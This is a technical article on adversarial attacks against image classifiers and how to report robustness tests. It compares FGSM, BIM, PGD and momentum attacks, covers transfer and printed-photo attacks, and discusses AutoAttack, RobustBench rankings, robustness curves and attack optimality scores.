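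With the same amount of computation, Spiking-PGD was a stronger attack than BIM, PGD and BIM with momentum on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, especially when computation was limited. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary PGD training with less than 30% of the computation. These figures count the share of operations that the method performs in full, so running time may fall by less. The method is more useful for training than for a final robustness test, where a few extra minutes of computation per image rarely matter.

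### A short checklist

1. Check what share of the gradient entries are exactly zero. If many are, rescale the logits or change the loss.
2. Run APGD with cross-entropy and with a logit-based loss. With ordinary PGD, try several step sizes, such as ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε.
3. Start with 100 steps and double the number until the success rate stops rising.
4. Use at least 10 random starting points.
5. Save every misclassified image, and confirm that it lies within ε of the original.
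6. Compare the result with FGSM, a much larger budget, random noise and a gradient-free attack.
7. Look closely at any image that a weaker attack breaks and the main attack does not.
8. Report the loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts with the accuracy.

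## When the attacker cannot see the model's gradients

Someone attacking a phone app or a web service usually cannot compute gradients on the model behind it. They can instead query the service many times, as Square Attack does, or use a transfer attack, which makes adversarial images on a different model (the source) and sends them to the model under attack (the victim). Transfer attacks can work without any queries because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

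BIM beats FGSM on almost every model whose gradients the attacker can see. In transfer attacks, FGSM often does better.

### Four Inception networks

Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer between four undefended ImageNet networks, labelled A to D. A and B were Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. C was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and D was an Inception v4. For each attack, they used one network to alter 1,000 images at a budget of 16/255, then classified the altered images with all four.

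The transfer rate is the share of images that the victim misclassified after the attack, among those that the source classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. The victim's error rate on all 1,000 altered images is reported separately. The means below cover the 12 pairs of different networks.

| Attack | Transfer rate, range | Transfer rate, mean | Victim's error rate on all images, mean |
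|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47% to 59% | 54% | 51% |
| BIM | 30% to 46% | 39% | 46% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 9% to 15% | 12% | 31% |

By transfer rate, the ranking is the exact reverse of the earlier one on the source networks themselves.

### Which images to count

FGSM's lead shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5 when the comparison includes every image. For attacks transferred from A to B, the victim's error rate was 52% under FGSM and 51% under BIM. For those transferred from A to D, it was 45% and 42%.

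The transfer rate favours FGSM because it excludes the images on which FGSM failed to fool the source network. Network A classified about 780 of the 1,000 images correctly before any attack. Its error rate was 65% under FGSM and 78% under BIM, so assuming it still misclassified the other 220, FGSM fooled it on about 430 of the 780 and BIM on about 560. At transfer rates of 56% and 46%, about 240 of the FGSM images and 260 of the BIM images also fooled network B, so BIM fooled both networks on slightly more images despite its lower transfer rate.

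The error rate on all images is also flawed because it includes mistakes the networks make without an attack. They misclassify roughly one unmodified image in five, so those mistakes account for most of the 31% error rate under the least-likely-label attack.

The transfer rate suits an attacker who can discard failures before sending anything, and the error rate suits one who has to use every image. For comparing attacks, it is cleaner to start with images that every network in the test classifies correctly and count all of them. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) did this with 1,000 images. Across 12 pairs of undefended ImageNet networks, FGSM fooled the victim on an average of 28.6% of images and BIM on 24.2%, though BIM did better on two of the pairs.

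The near tie in Kurakin's error rates also depends on counting any wrong label as an error. FGSM images made on A pushed the correct label out of B's five most likely labels 28% of the time, compared with 17% for BIM. FGSM seems to transfer better from a single source, but how much better varies a lot with the measure.

### Overfitting to the source

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights, but did not test this. The earlier two-pixel example shows how such overfitting could happen. The source's margin was 0.12 − a − 0.1b + 10ab, and at a budget of 0.075 the iterative attack succeeded while FGSM failed. Suppose the victim has the same slopes at the original image but no curved term, with a margin of 0.08 − a − 0.1b.

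| Attack | a | b | Source margin | Victim margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.094 | −0.0025 |
| Iterative | 0.075 | −0.075 | −0.004 | 0.0125 |

The iterative attack fools only the source, because it lowers the second pixel to exploit the term 10ab, which the victim does not have. FGSM uses only the starting slopes, which both models share, and it fools only the victim. Real networks will differ in their starting slopes too, so the example exaggerates FGSM's advantage.

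The term 10ab is an interaction, meaning the combined effect of the two changes differs from the sum of their separate effects. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) proves that multi-step attacks tend to produce changes with larger interactions, and gives evidence and a partial proof that larger interactions go with worse transfer.

When Dong and colleagues increased BIM's steps from 1 to 10 on an Inception v3, the attack's success on other networks gradually fell.

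Overfitting may not be the only cause, because FGSM also makes a larger total change than BIM at the same budget. At a budget of 16, FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by 16 levels. Under BIM with ten steps of 1.6, a pixel value that rises seven times and falls three times ends 6.4 levels from where it began.

Liu and colleagues compared a single step along the raw gradient with an iterative optimisation attack, at about the same root mean square change. The single step transferred about as well or better, which fits the overfitting explanation. But they report that FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, transferred worse than either. Some of FGSM's lead over BIM may therefore come from using more of the perturbation budget.

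### Momentum and several source models

Dong and colleagues changed BIM so that each step depends on all the gradients so far. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total G and uses its sign:

Gₖ₊₁ = μGₖ + ∇L(xₖ, y) / ‖∇L(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(Gₖ₊₁)

G starts at zero. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps, so no pixel can change by more than the budget. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, where G is the sum of all the normalised gradients.

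Suppose one pixel's normalised gradients over three steps are 3, −1 and −1, in some small unit. BIM raises the pixel once and lowers it twice. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM has running totals of 3, 2 and 1, so it raises the pixel all three times. A brief change in the gradient's sign, which may be a quirk of the source model, therefore doesn't reverse the pixel's update. Dong and colleagues found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM. They add that this also makes the total change larger, so the attack's success doesn't show whether the larger change or the reduced sensitivity to the source model's quirks is responsible.

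Their other improvement was to attack several source models at once by averaging the models' logits. The table gives mean success rates at a budget of 16/255. The attacks in the first three numeric columns use one source model at a time. Those in the last column use three undefended source models against a fourth undefended network.

| Attack | On the source | On other undefended networks | On adversarially trained networks | From three sources |
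|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.4% | 28.6% | 10.6% | 40.1% |
| BIM | 99.5% | 24.2% | 7.0% | 57.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% | 78.8% |

When the attacks were computed on three source models together, BIM transferred better than FGSM to all four victim models. This is the best evidence here that BIM overfits to a single source model, since a perturbation that has to fool three networks can rely less on the quirks of any one of them. FGSM's advantage in transfer is therefore specific to attacks computed on a single source.

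The adversarially trained networks had trained partly on adversarial images made on other models, to protect them against transfer. When Dong and colleagues attacked them using six source models at once, MI-FGSM fooled them 23% to 40% of the time, BIM 10% to 19% and FGSM 6% to 15%. The poor transfer of iterative images, which Kurakin and colleagues had concluded gives models some indirect protection, was mostly a weakness of BIM.

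### Transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026

The reversal between FGSM and BIM still appears in current tests. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255 and tested them on 12 other models, five of them defended. FGSM beat BIM (usually called I-FGSM in papers on transfer) on all 12.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Seven undefended victims, mean | Adversarially trained victim |
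|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 28.5% | 40.0% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 34.3% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 54.6% | 41.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 86.7% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 96.5% | 60.9% |

VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby images. MEF looks for images where the loss is high throughout the surrounding region, since a narrow peak is less likely to exist in another model's loss. OPS averages over many random transformations and perturbations of the image. These attacks compute many more gradients than FGSM or BIM, and Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report this extra computation.

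The success rate in the last column counts every wrong label. The first four attacks score almost the same, so most of their errors are probably ones the adversarially trained model makes without an attack. If so, only MEF and OPS add many errors.

Wang and colleagues found that several attacks published after VMI-FGSM transfer worse than it does, which they blame on comparisons against weak baselines.

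Success also depends on the victim's architecture. FGSM images from the ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 54.6% of the time and a vision transformer only 11.9% of the time. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) describes an attack that modifies its vision-transformer sources to make them more varied. Combined with BIM, the attack raised the success rate on LeViT-256, another transformer-based network, from 78.6% to 95.4%, but it was considerably less successful on victims with a different kind of architecture.

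Making another model output a chosen label is harder than making it misclassify an image. With 300 steps, the targeted attack that did best on the seven undefended models produced the chosen label 78% of the time on average, but only 0.2% of the time on the adversarially trained model. OPS succeeded 24% of the time on average on the undefended models and 45% of the time on the adversarially trained one.

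FGSM also outperforms PGD against classifiers that are not neural networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) covers older classifiers, such as nearest-neighbour methods, that receive a summary of an image's edges instead of its pixels. FGSM images made on a neural network lowered accuracy more than PGD images did in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings. The paper suggests this is because FGSM disturbs edges directly, while PGD exploits features of the source network that the edge summary discards.

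Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, write that iterative methods have been proved to transfer worse than single-step ones. That is too strong, because the ranking changes with several sources. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, say that momentum attacks usually transfer well, while attacks that use only the current gradient are often harder to see. Their own attack replaces the sign with a step scaled by past momentum.

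### Printed photographs

Kurakin and colleagues tested a related kind of uncertainty in their physical-world paper. The attacker knew the classifier, an Inception v3, but did not account for how printing and photographing would change the image. The researchers printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs automatically and classified them.

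They report a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly once photographed. Each experiment began with 102 images, either drawn at random or selected because the attack had fooled the model with at least 80% confidence. These are the results at a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images | Accuracy on photographs, random images |
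|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% | 36.4% |
| BIM | 40.4% | 60.0% | 49.0% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 72.2% | 87.5% | 60.0% |

Like the transfer rate, the destruction rate excludes images on which the attack failed from the start. But here FGSM is also the most effective attack when all images are counted, since it left the lowest accuracy on photographs of the adversarial images. Accuracy on photographs of the clean images was 71% to 80%.

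Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative attacks make subtler changes, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Selecting the images that fooled the model most confidently before printing made FGSM images more likely to still fool it after being printed and photographed, but made iterative ones less likely to.

FGSM's advantage is less clear at smaller budgets. At 4/255, the destruction rates on random images were 46.7% for FGSM and 52.4% for BIM, and accuracy on the photographs was lower for BIM (48.0%) than for FGSM (52.9%). But each experiment used different images, and the photographs in the BIM experiment were harder to classify even when clean, with 63.7% accuracy compared with 72.5% in the FGSM experiment. A typical destruction rate on random images is also based on only about 50 successful attacks, so differences of a few points mean little.

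Tests on 1,000 images with simulated changes gave the same ranking. Changing brightness or contrast removed the adversarial effect from fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression removed it from many more, up to 80–90% of the images from iterative attacks.

### Testing a defence with transferred images

None of this makes FGSM a better test when the tester has the model's gradients. An attacker can use an image that fools other networks or still works after being printed, but a robustness test concerns only one model, so the attack should overfit to that model.

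Transferred images are still a useful check on a white-box attack, because neither they nor gradient-free attacks should succeed more often than the white-box attack does. If either does, the defence probably has obfuscated gradients, as *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes. The check works best when the images come from an undefended model of the same architecture, because attacks transfer better between similar networks. FGSM images take little computation to add, but MI-FGSM images are more likely to reveal a problem.

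A claim that a model resists attackers without gradient access needs much stronger evidence than a test with transferred FGSM images. The undefended vision transformer in Wang's benchmark misclassified only 11.9% of the FGSM images from the ResNet-50, but 90.6% of the OPS images.

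## Reporting attack strength: per-image worst case, curves and distance from the best known attack

A thorough robustness test runs several attacks on the same model. The tester has to combine the results image by image, because two attacks with the same success rate can succeed on different images.

### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose two attacks at the same budget each break three of the same ten images:

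| | Images broken | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 2, 3 | 70% |
| Attack B | 3, 4, 5 | 70% |
| A and B together | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

An attacker who can run both attacks breaks five images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 50%. A tester can't calculate this from the two totals alone, because it would be 70% if both attacks had broken the same three images and 40% if they had broken six different ones. The tester therefore needs to save each attack's result for every image.

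This is the per-image worst case over attacks. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. With minimum-norm attacks, the tester keeps the smallest distance that any attack found:

d*(x) = min(d_A(x), d_B(x), …)

"Worst" here means worst for the model, unlike Carlini and Wagner's worst case over targets. The same rule applies to random restarts, loss functions and target labels, as long as all the runs attack the same trained network.

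Models that add randomness need a different rule. If such a model misclassifies an unperturbed image 10% of the time, 20 attempts with an attack that does nothing will still produce at least one error 88% of the time. Croce and Hein therefore run the model five times on each adversarial image and use the attack with the best average result for that image.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed combination of this kind, with no settings for the user to tune. It contains four attacks:

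1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps and one starting point.
2. APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses gradients, with 100 steps towards each of the same nine labels.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The standard code runs the attacks in order and drops each image once an attack breaks it. Croce and colleagues show a short run with only two APGD attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 correctly. The first attack broke 19 of these, and the second broke one of the remaining 27, so robust accuracy was 26 out of 50, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack had left robust accuracy at 58%.

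Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one. For 13 of them, it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

The table shows accuracy under each attack for five of these models. The first four are CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and the last is an MNIST model at 0.3.

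| Model's developers | Cross-entropy APGD | Targeted DLR APGD | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
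| Zhang and colleagues (MNIST) | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

Combining the attacks usually adds little to the strongest one. For 15 of the 28 CIFAR-10 models in the main L-infinity results, accuracy under the combined attacks was within 0.1 percentage points of accuracy under the best single attack. The largest difference across all 28 was 2.17 points.

Combining the four attacks mainly protects against choosing the wrong one. The largest gap on any model between each attack and the best of the four was about 12 points for targeted APGD, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy APGD. Targeted APGD is therefore the best choice for a tester who can run only one, except on MNIST, where Square Attack was usually the strongest.

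AutoAttack is also efficient. Gowal and colleagues needed 180,000 gradient steps per image to reduce the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group to 44.05%, almost the same as AutoAttack's result.

### Current leaderboard figures

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated, usually with AutoAttack. The figures below are from April 2026 for CIFAR-10 and May 2026 for ImageNet. The models near the top of both lists date from 2024 or earlier.

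| Dataset and budget | Model | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest ranked, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Highest ranked, a Swin-L vision transformer | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wong and colleagues | 55.62% | 26.24% |
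| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.0% |

The second-ranked ImageNet model has 59.56% robust accuracy on the 5,000 evaluation images. It trails the leader by six images, too few to say which model is more robust.

On CIFAR-10, which model ranks first depends on the attack. The second-ranked model had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the leader's 73.71%. The second-ranked model replaces small variations in its internal values with their mean, which blocks useful gradients. APGD with an approximate gradient for that operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

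Testers have lowered accuracy below AutoAttack's result on 16 of the 99 CIFAR-10 models listed. The further drop was at most 0.13 percentage points on 11 models, mostly from adding the MultiTargeted attack, and more than two points on four. The largest drop was for the defence by Xiao and colleagues, where one more APGD restart and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added images that APGD had generated on the network the model was built from.

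AutoAttack is therefore accurate for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but less reliable for models with unusual components. Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the model. A model outside those limits should also be tested with an attack designed for it.

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. If d(x) is the smallest distance at which an attack breaks image x, the curve is

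ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε

Images that the model already misclassifies have a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the accuracy on unaltered images. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, while a fixed-budget attack must run at each budget.

By this definition the curve can never rise as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget may still use a smaller change. A plot of raw accuracies from a fixed-budget attack can rise, as in the ImageNet test by Kurakin and colleagues, where accuracy under a single-step attack was higher at a budget of 16 than at 8. Counting each image as broken from the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds prevents this.

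Curves of accuracy against perturbation budget matter because a ranking of models at one budget may not hold at another. Suppose fooling model P takes a change of 10/255 on every image, while fooling model Q takes 4/255 on half the images and 30/255 on the other half. At 8/255, P is 100% accurate and Q is 50% accurate, but at 12/255, P falls to 0% and Q stays at 50%.

Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) found similar changes in real models. Under L-infinity attacks, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking as the budget changed. At 4/255, one model had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and another had 45.2%, but their curves cross at a larger budget.

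They also score each model by its whole curve. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the comparison requires, and use those distances to draw an ideal curve. A model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the ideal one. These are the three highest-scoring CIFAR-10 models:

| Model's developers | Accuracy at 8/255 | Whole-curve score |
|---|---|---|
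| Gowal and colleagues | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| Cui and colleagues | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 67.8% | 83.7% |

The first model has the highest score but the lowest accuracy at 8/255, so its advantage almost certainly comes from larger budgets. That advantage may have little practical value, because larger changes are more likely to alter what people see in the picture. A whole-curve score doesn't require choosing a single budget, but it weights all budgets equally, including those at which the original label no longer fits. Publishing the curve lets readers look at the budgets they care about.

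### Scoring an attack against the best known one

A curve can also measure how good an attack is. Cinà and colleagues run many attacks on the same model and keep the smallest distance found for each image. These distances give the curve of the best known attack, which no single attack in the pool can beat. An attack's optimality measures how close its own curve comes to this one:

optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the best known curve)

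Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known attack breaks every image. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack that always finds the best known distance scores 1, and one that never breaks a correctly classified image within ε₀ scores 0. The formula in Cinà's paper has ρ(ε₀) where Scionis and colleagues print ρ(0), but ρ(ε₀) must be a misprint, because the best known curve is zero at ε₀.

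Take a model that classifies two images correctly, with distances in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best known distance | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Attack's distance | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The best known attack breaks both images by a budget of 4, so ε₀ is 4. Its curve is at 1 from 0 to 2 and at 0.5 from 2 to 4, which gives an area of 2 + 1 = 3. The other attack's curve stays at 1 until 3, so its area is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Since ρ(0) is 1, the attack's optimality is

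(4 − 3.5) / (4 − 3) = 0.5

The area under a curve equals the mean distance over all images, with failures and distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Because it includes failures, the score avoids the problem with averages over successes only.

However, one very robust image can raise the score a lot. Suppose the example has a third image, for which both attacks find a distance of 20. Then ε₀ is 20, the areas are 8.67 and 9, and the score is 11/11.33, or 0.97. The score has almost doubled, although the attack still needs a change 50% larger than necessary on the first image. Meaningful differences can therefore remain even when scores are high, and scores for different models or sets of images are only roughly comparable.

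The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. Adding an attack that finds smaller distances can change the scores of the existing attacks even though their results stay the same.

### AttackBench results

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks. Its L-infinity tests on CIFAR-10 cover 33 implementations and five models. Each attack may use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Once an attack reaches that limit, the benchmark returns the correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can make no further progress. The benchmark saves the closest adversarial image found at any point, so attacks are not penalized for returning only their last image.

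These are the optimality scores. The mean for PGD follows from the five results in its column.

| Model | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.2% | 98.4% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Certified defence | 84.1% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 62.1% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Defence with obfuscated gradients | 51.8% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 94.7% |
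| Adversarial training with extra data | 60.3% | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.8% |
| Mean | 62.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 97.6% |

The optimality scores show that FGSM usually needs a larger change to the image than BIM. Success rates at unlimited budget barely reflect this difference, at 97.6% for FGSM and 99.9% for BIM. Carlini and Wagner's best-case results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern.

FGSM does best on the certified defence, perhaps because training for certification makes the loss closer to linear. BIM does poorly only on the defence with obfuscated gradients, where targeted APGD is 11 points better. Targeted APGD has the highest mean, but it is not the best choice for every model: BIM beats it by two points on the model trained for unseen attacks.

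FGSM used about 60 passes per image and BIM almost all of its 2,000, so BIM had far more computation. That only partly explains FGSM's weakness, because a few well-chosen steps are much more effective than one even with about the same computation. TrustRegion, a minimum-norm attack, scored 84.9% on the ordinary model with about 24 passes, and 91.4% with about 65 on the model trained with extra data. FGSM scored 56.2% and 60.3% on the same models.

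FGSM's score would probably be slightly higher if the search had tried every whole-number budget, as recommended earlier.

Some optimality scores for attacks that often fail do not fit the formula. One implementation of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass on the ordinary model. Its success rate was 5.2%, exactly the model's error rate without an attack, so its optimality should be 0, but Cinà and colleagues list it as 66%. The high scores for BIM and APGD are probably sound because these attacks succeeded on nearly every image, but scores for attacks with many failures are less trustworthy.

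### The same attack in different libraries

FGSM scored the same in all five libraries that include it. Iterative attacks have more settings, and their results varied much more. These are the scores for PGD on two of the models:

| Library | Ordinary training | Adversarial training with extra data |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| TorchAttacks | 88.6% | 97.8% |
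| DeepRobust | 86.0% | 97.9% |
| ART | 77.4% | 96.8% |

No library was best on both models. The libraries' default settings probably explain much of the variation, since Cinà and colleagues did not tune them.

Some of the larger differences between APGD implementations come from particular settings. On CIFAR-10, the original code averaged 97.5% and the ART version 77.5%. ART uses five starting points by default instead of one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. ART's version is weaker under this limit on passes, but not necessarily with unlimited computation.

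On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97.0%. The original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the loss often matters more than the step rule.

Batch size can also change the result completely. The APGD implementation that stopped after one forward pass had been attacking 128 images at a time. When it attacked one image at a time, its success rate was 100% and its optimality 98.5%. A report should therefore give the batch size as well as the attack's name, along with the library, its version, the loss, the number of starting points and any other changed settings.

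### Building a stronger combination

Because different attacks find the smallest change on different images, a good combination should beat any single attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how to choose the attacks automatically, using those in AutoAttack as building blocks. Scionis and colleagues extend this idea from one budget to the whole curve.

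Their method starts with no attacks. At each stage, it gives more passes to whichever attack in a pool would raise average optimality the most per extra pass. They used 17 models to build attack combinations with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, then tested these combinations on 13 other models, with 1,000 images each.

Under L-infinity attacks, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 10 of the 13 new models. The combination averaged 99.57% and AutoAttack 99.23%, so both were close to the best known distances. With only 4,000 passes, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on nine models.

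The method of comparison may explain part of this gap of a third of a percentage point. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines, which could introduce small errors between those points.

AutoAttack did better at the customary budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, where the largest combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models and left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. AutoAttack also used less computation, averaging between 192 and 6,691 passes per image depending on how quickly it broke each model, while the largest combination has a limit of 12,000. AutoAttack is therefore the better choice for reporting a single robust accuracy figure at a customary budget, while the new combinations are more useful for drawing a full curve.

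The combinations contain no gradient-free attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the combinations do not reliably evaluate models with obfuscated gradients. A tester should at least add Square Attack for such models.

Scionis and colleagues suggest using the smallest combination to screen new models. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older model's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new model, because further passes can only lower its curve. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it does not prove that the older model is more robust, because a stronger attack might lower that model's curve too.

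### How close the best known attack is to the truth

An optimality of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool found a smaller change. If every attack misses the same adversarial image, the score does not reflect it. On some networks, mathematical verification can measure the gap between the smallest change found and the smallest that exists.

One approach is to compare an attack's result with a certified lower bound, since the true robust accuracy must lie between the two. Croce and Hein's results and RobustBench include two networks by Zhang and colleagues for which these bounds are close:

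| Network | Certified lower bound | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.32% | 93.96% | 0.64 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.24% | 32.64% | 0.40 points |

AutoAttack's figures are therefore almost exact on these networks. On the MNIST network, its figure is this close only because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. The best gradient attack gave a robust accuracy of 94.88%, which is at least 0.9 points too high.

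A second approach finds the exact minimum distance for each image. Many networks are made of units that output either their input or zero. Fixing which units output zero makes the rest of the calculation linear and easy to solve. A verifier searches through the possible combinations of zero and nonzero units, ruling out large groups at once. For a given budget, it either finds an adversarial image or proves that none exists. Repeating the search at different budgets narrows down the minimum distance as precisely as needed.

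In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Nicholas Carlini, Guy Katz and two colleagues compared attack distances with the true minimum for a small MNIST network. The L-infinity distances from Carlini and Wagner's attack were on average roughly a tenth larger than the minimum. If an attack's distances were all exactly 10% too large, the robust accuracy measured with that attack at 8/255 would be the model's true robust accuracy at about 7.3/255.

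Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake measured the error at a fixed budget in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, also from 2017. For one MNIST network at a budget of 0.1, they proved that exactly 4.38% of test images were already misclassified or had an adversarial image within the budget. PGD had found 4.11%, so it missed about 27 of the 10,000 images.

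These gaps are small, but they come from small networks or from networks trained to make verification easier. The number of patterns can double with each additional unit, so exact verification is generally impractical for networks as large as those at the top of the leaderboards. The best evidence for those networks is indirect. For example, Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks and usually gained very little over AutoAttack. Such evidence cannot rule out adversarial images that all these attacks miss.

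### A model results table

The table below shows one way to report a robustness test, using invented numbers. The model classifies 900 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and every attack has a budget of 8/255. Failures are the images among those 900 that the model still classifies correctly after the attack.

| Attack | Target labels | Steps and starting points | Broken | Failures | Robust accuracy | Passes per image |
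|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None (untargeted) | 1 step, 1 start | 270 | 630 | 63.0% | 3 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | None (untargeted) | 100 steps, 10 starts | 380 | 520 | 52.0% | 2,010 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | All 9 wrong labels | 100 steps, 1 start each | 395 | 505 | 50.5% | 1,809 |
| Square Attack | None (untargeted) | 5,000 queries, 1 start | 310 | 590 | 59.0% | 5,000 |
| All four, per image | Any wrong label counts | As above | 402 | 498 | 49.8% | 8,822 |

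The main result, in the last row, is that the four attacks together broke seven images that targeted APGD alone did not. The pass counts are upper limits and include one final check for each gradient run. A tester who drops each image once an attack breaks it would need fewer passes, but would not learn how strong each attack is on its own.

With 1,000 images, the 49.8% has a sampling margin of error of about three percentage points. A comparison with another model should use the same images and report, for each model, how many it classifies correctly under attack that the other misclassifies.

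If a claim concerns targeted attacks or distances, the report needs a second table. This invented example shows results for a targeted minimum-norm attack on the same 900 images, with a largest allowed distance of 64/255:

| Case over targets | Labels tried per image | Success rate | Failures | Median distance, failures as infinite | Mean distance over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 9 | 100% | 0 | 9/255 | 10/255 |
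| Average | 1, at random | 96% | 36 | 15/255 | 16/255 |
| Worst | 9 | 88% | 108 | 22/255 | 21/255 |

For the per-image worst case, the mean is lower than the median because the mean leaves out 108 failures. Publishing the distance for every image, along with the image's number in the test set, lets other researchers draw the curve, add their own attacks and recalculate the per-image worst case without repeating the original runs.
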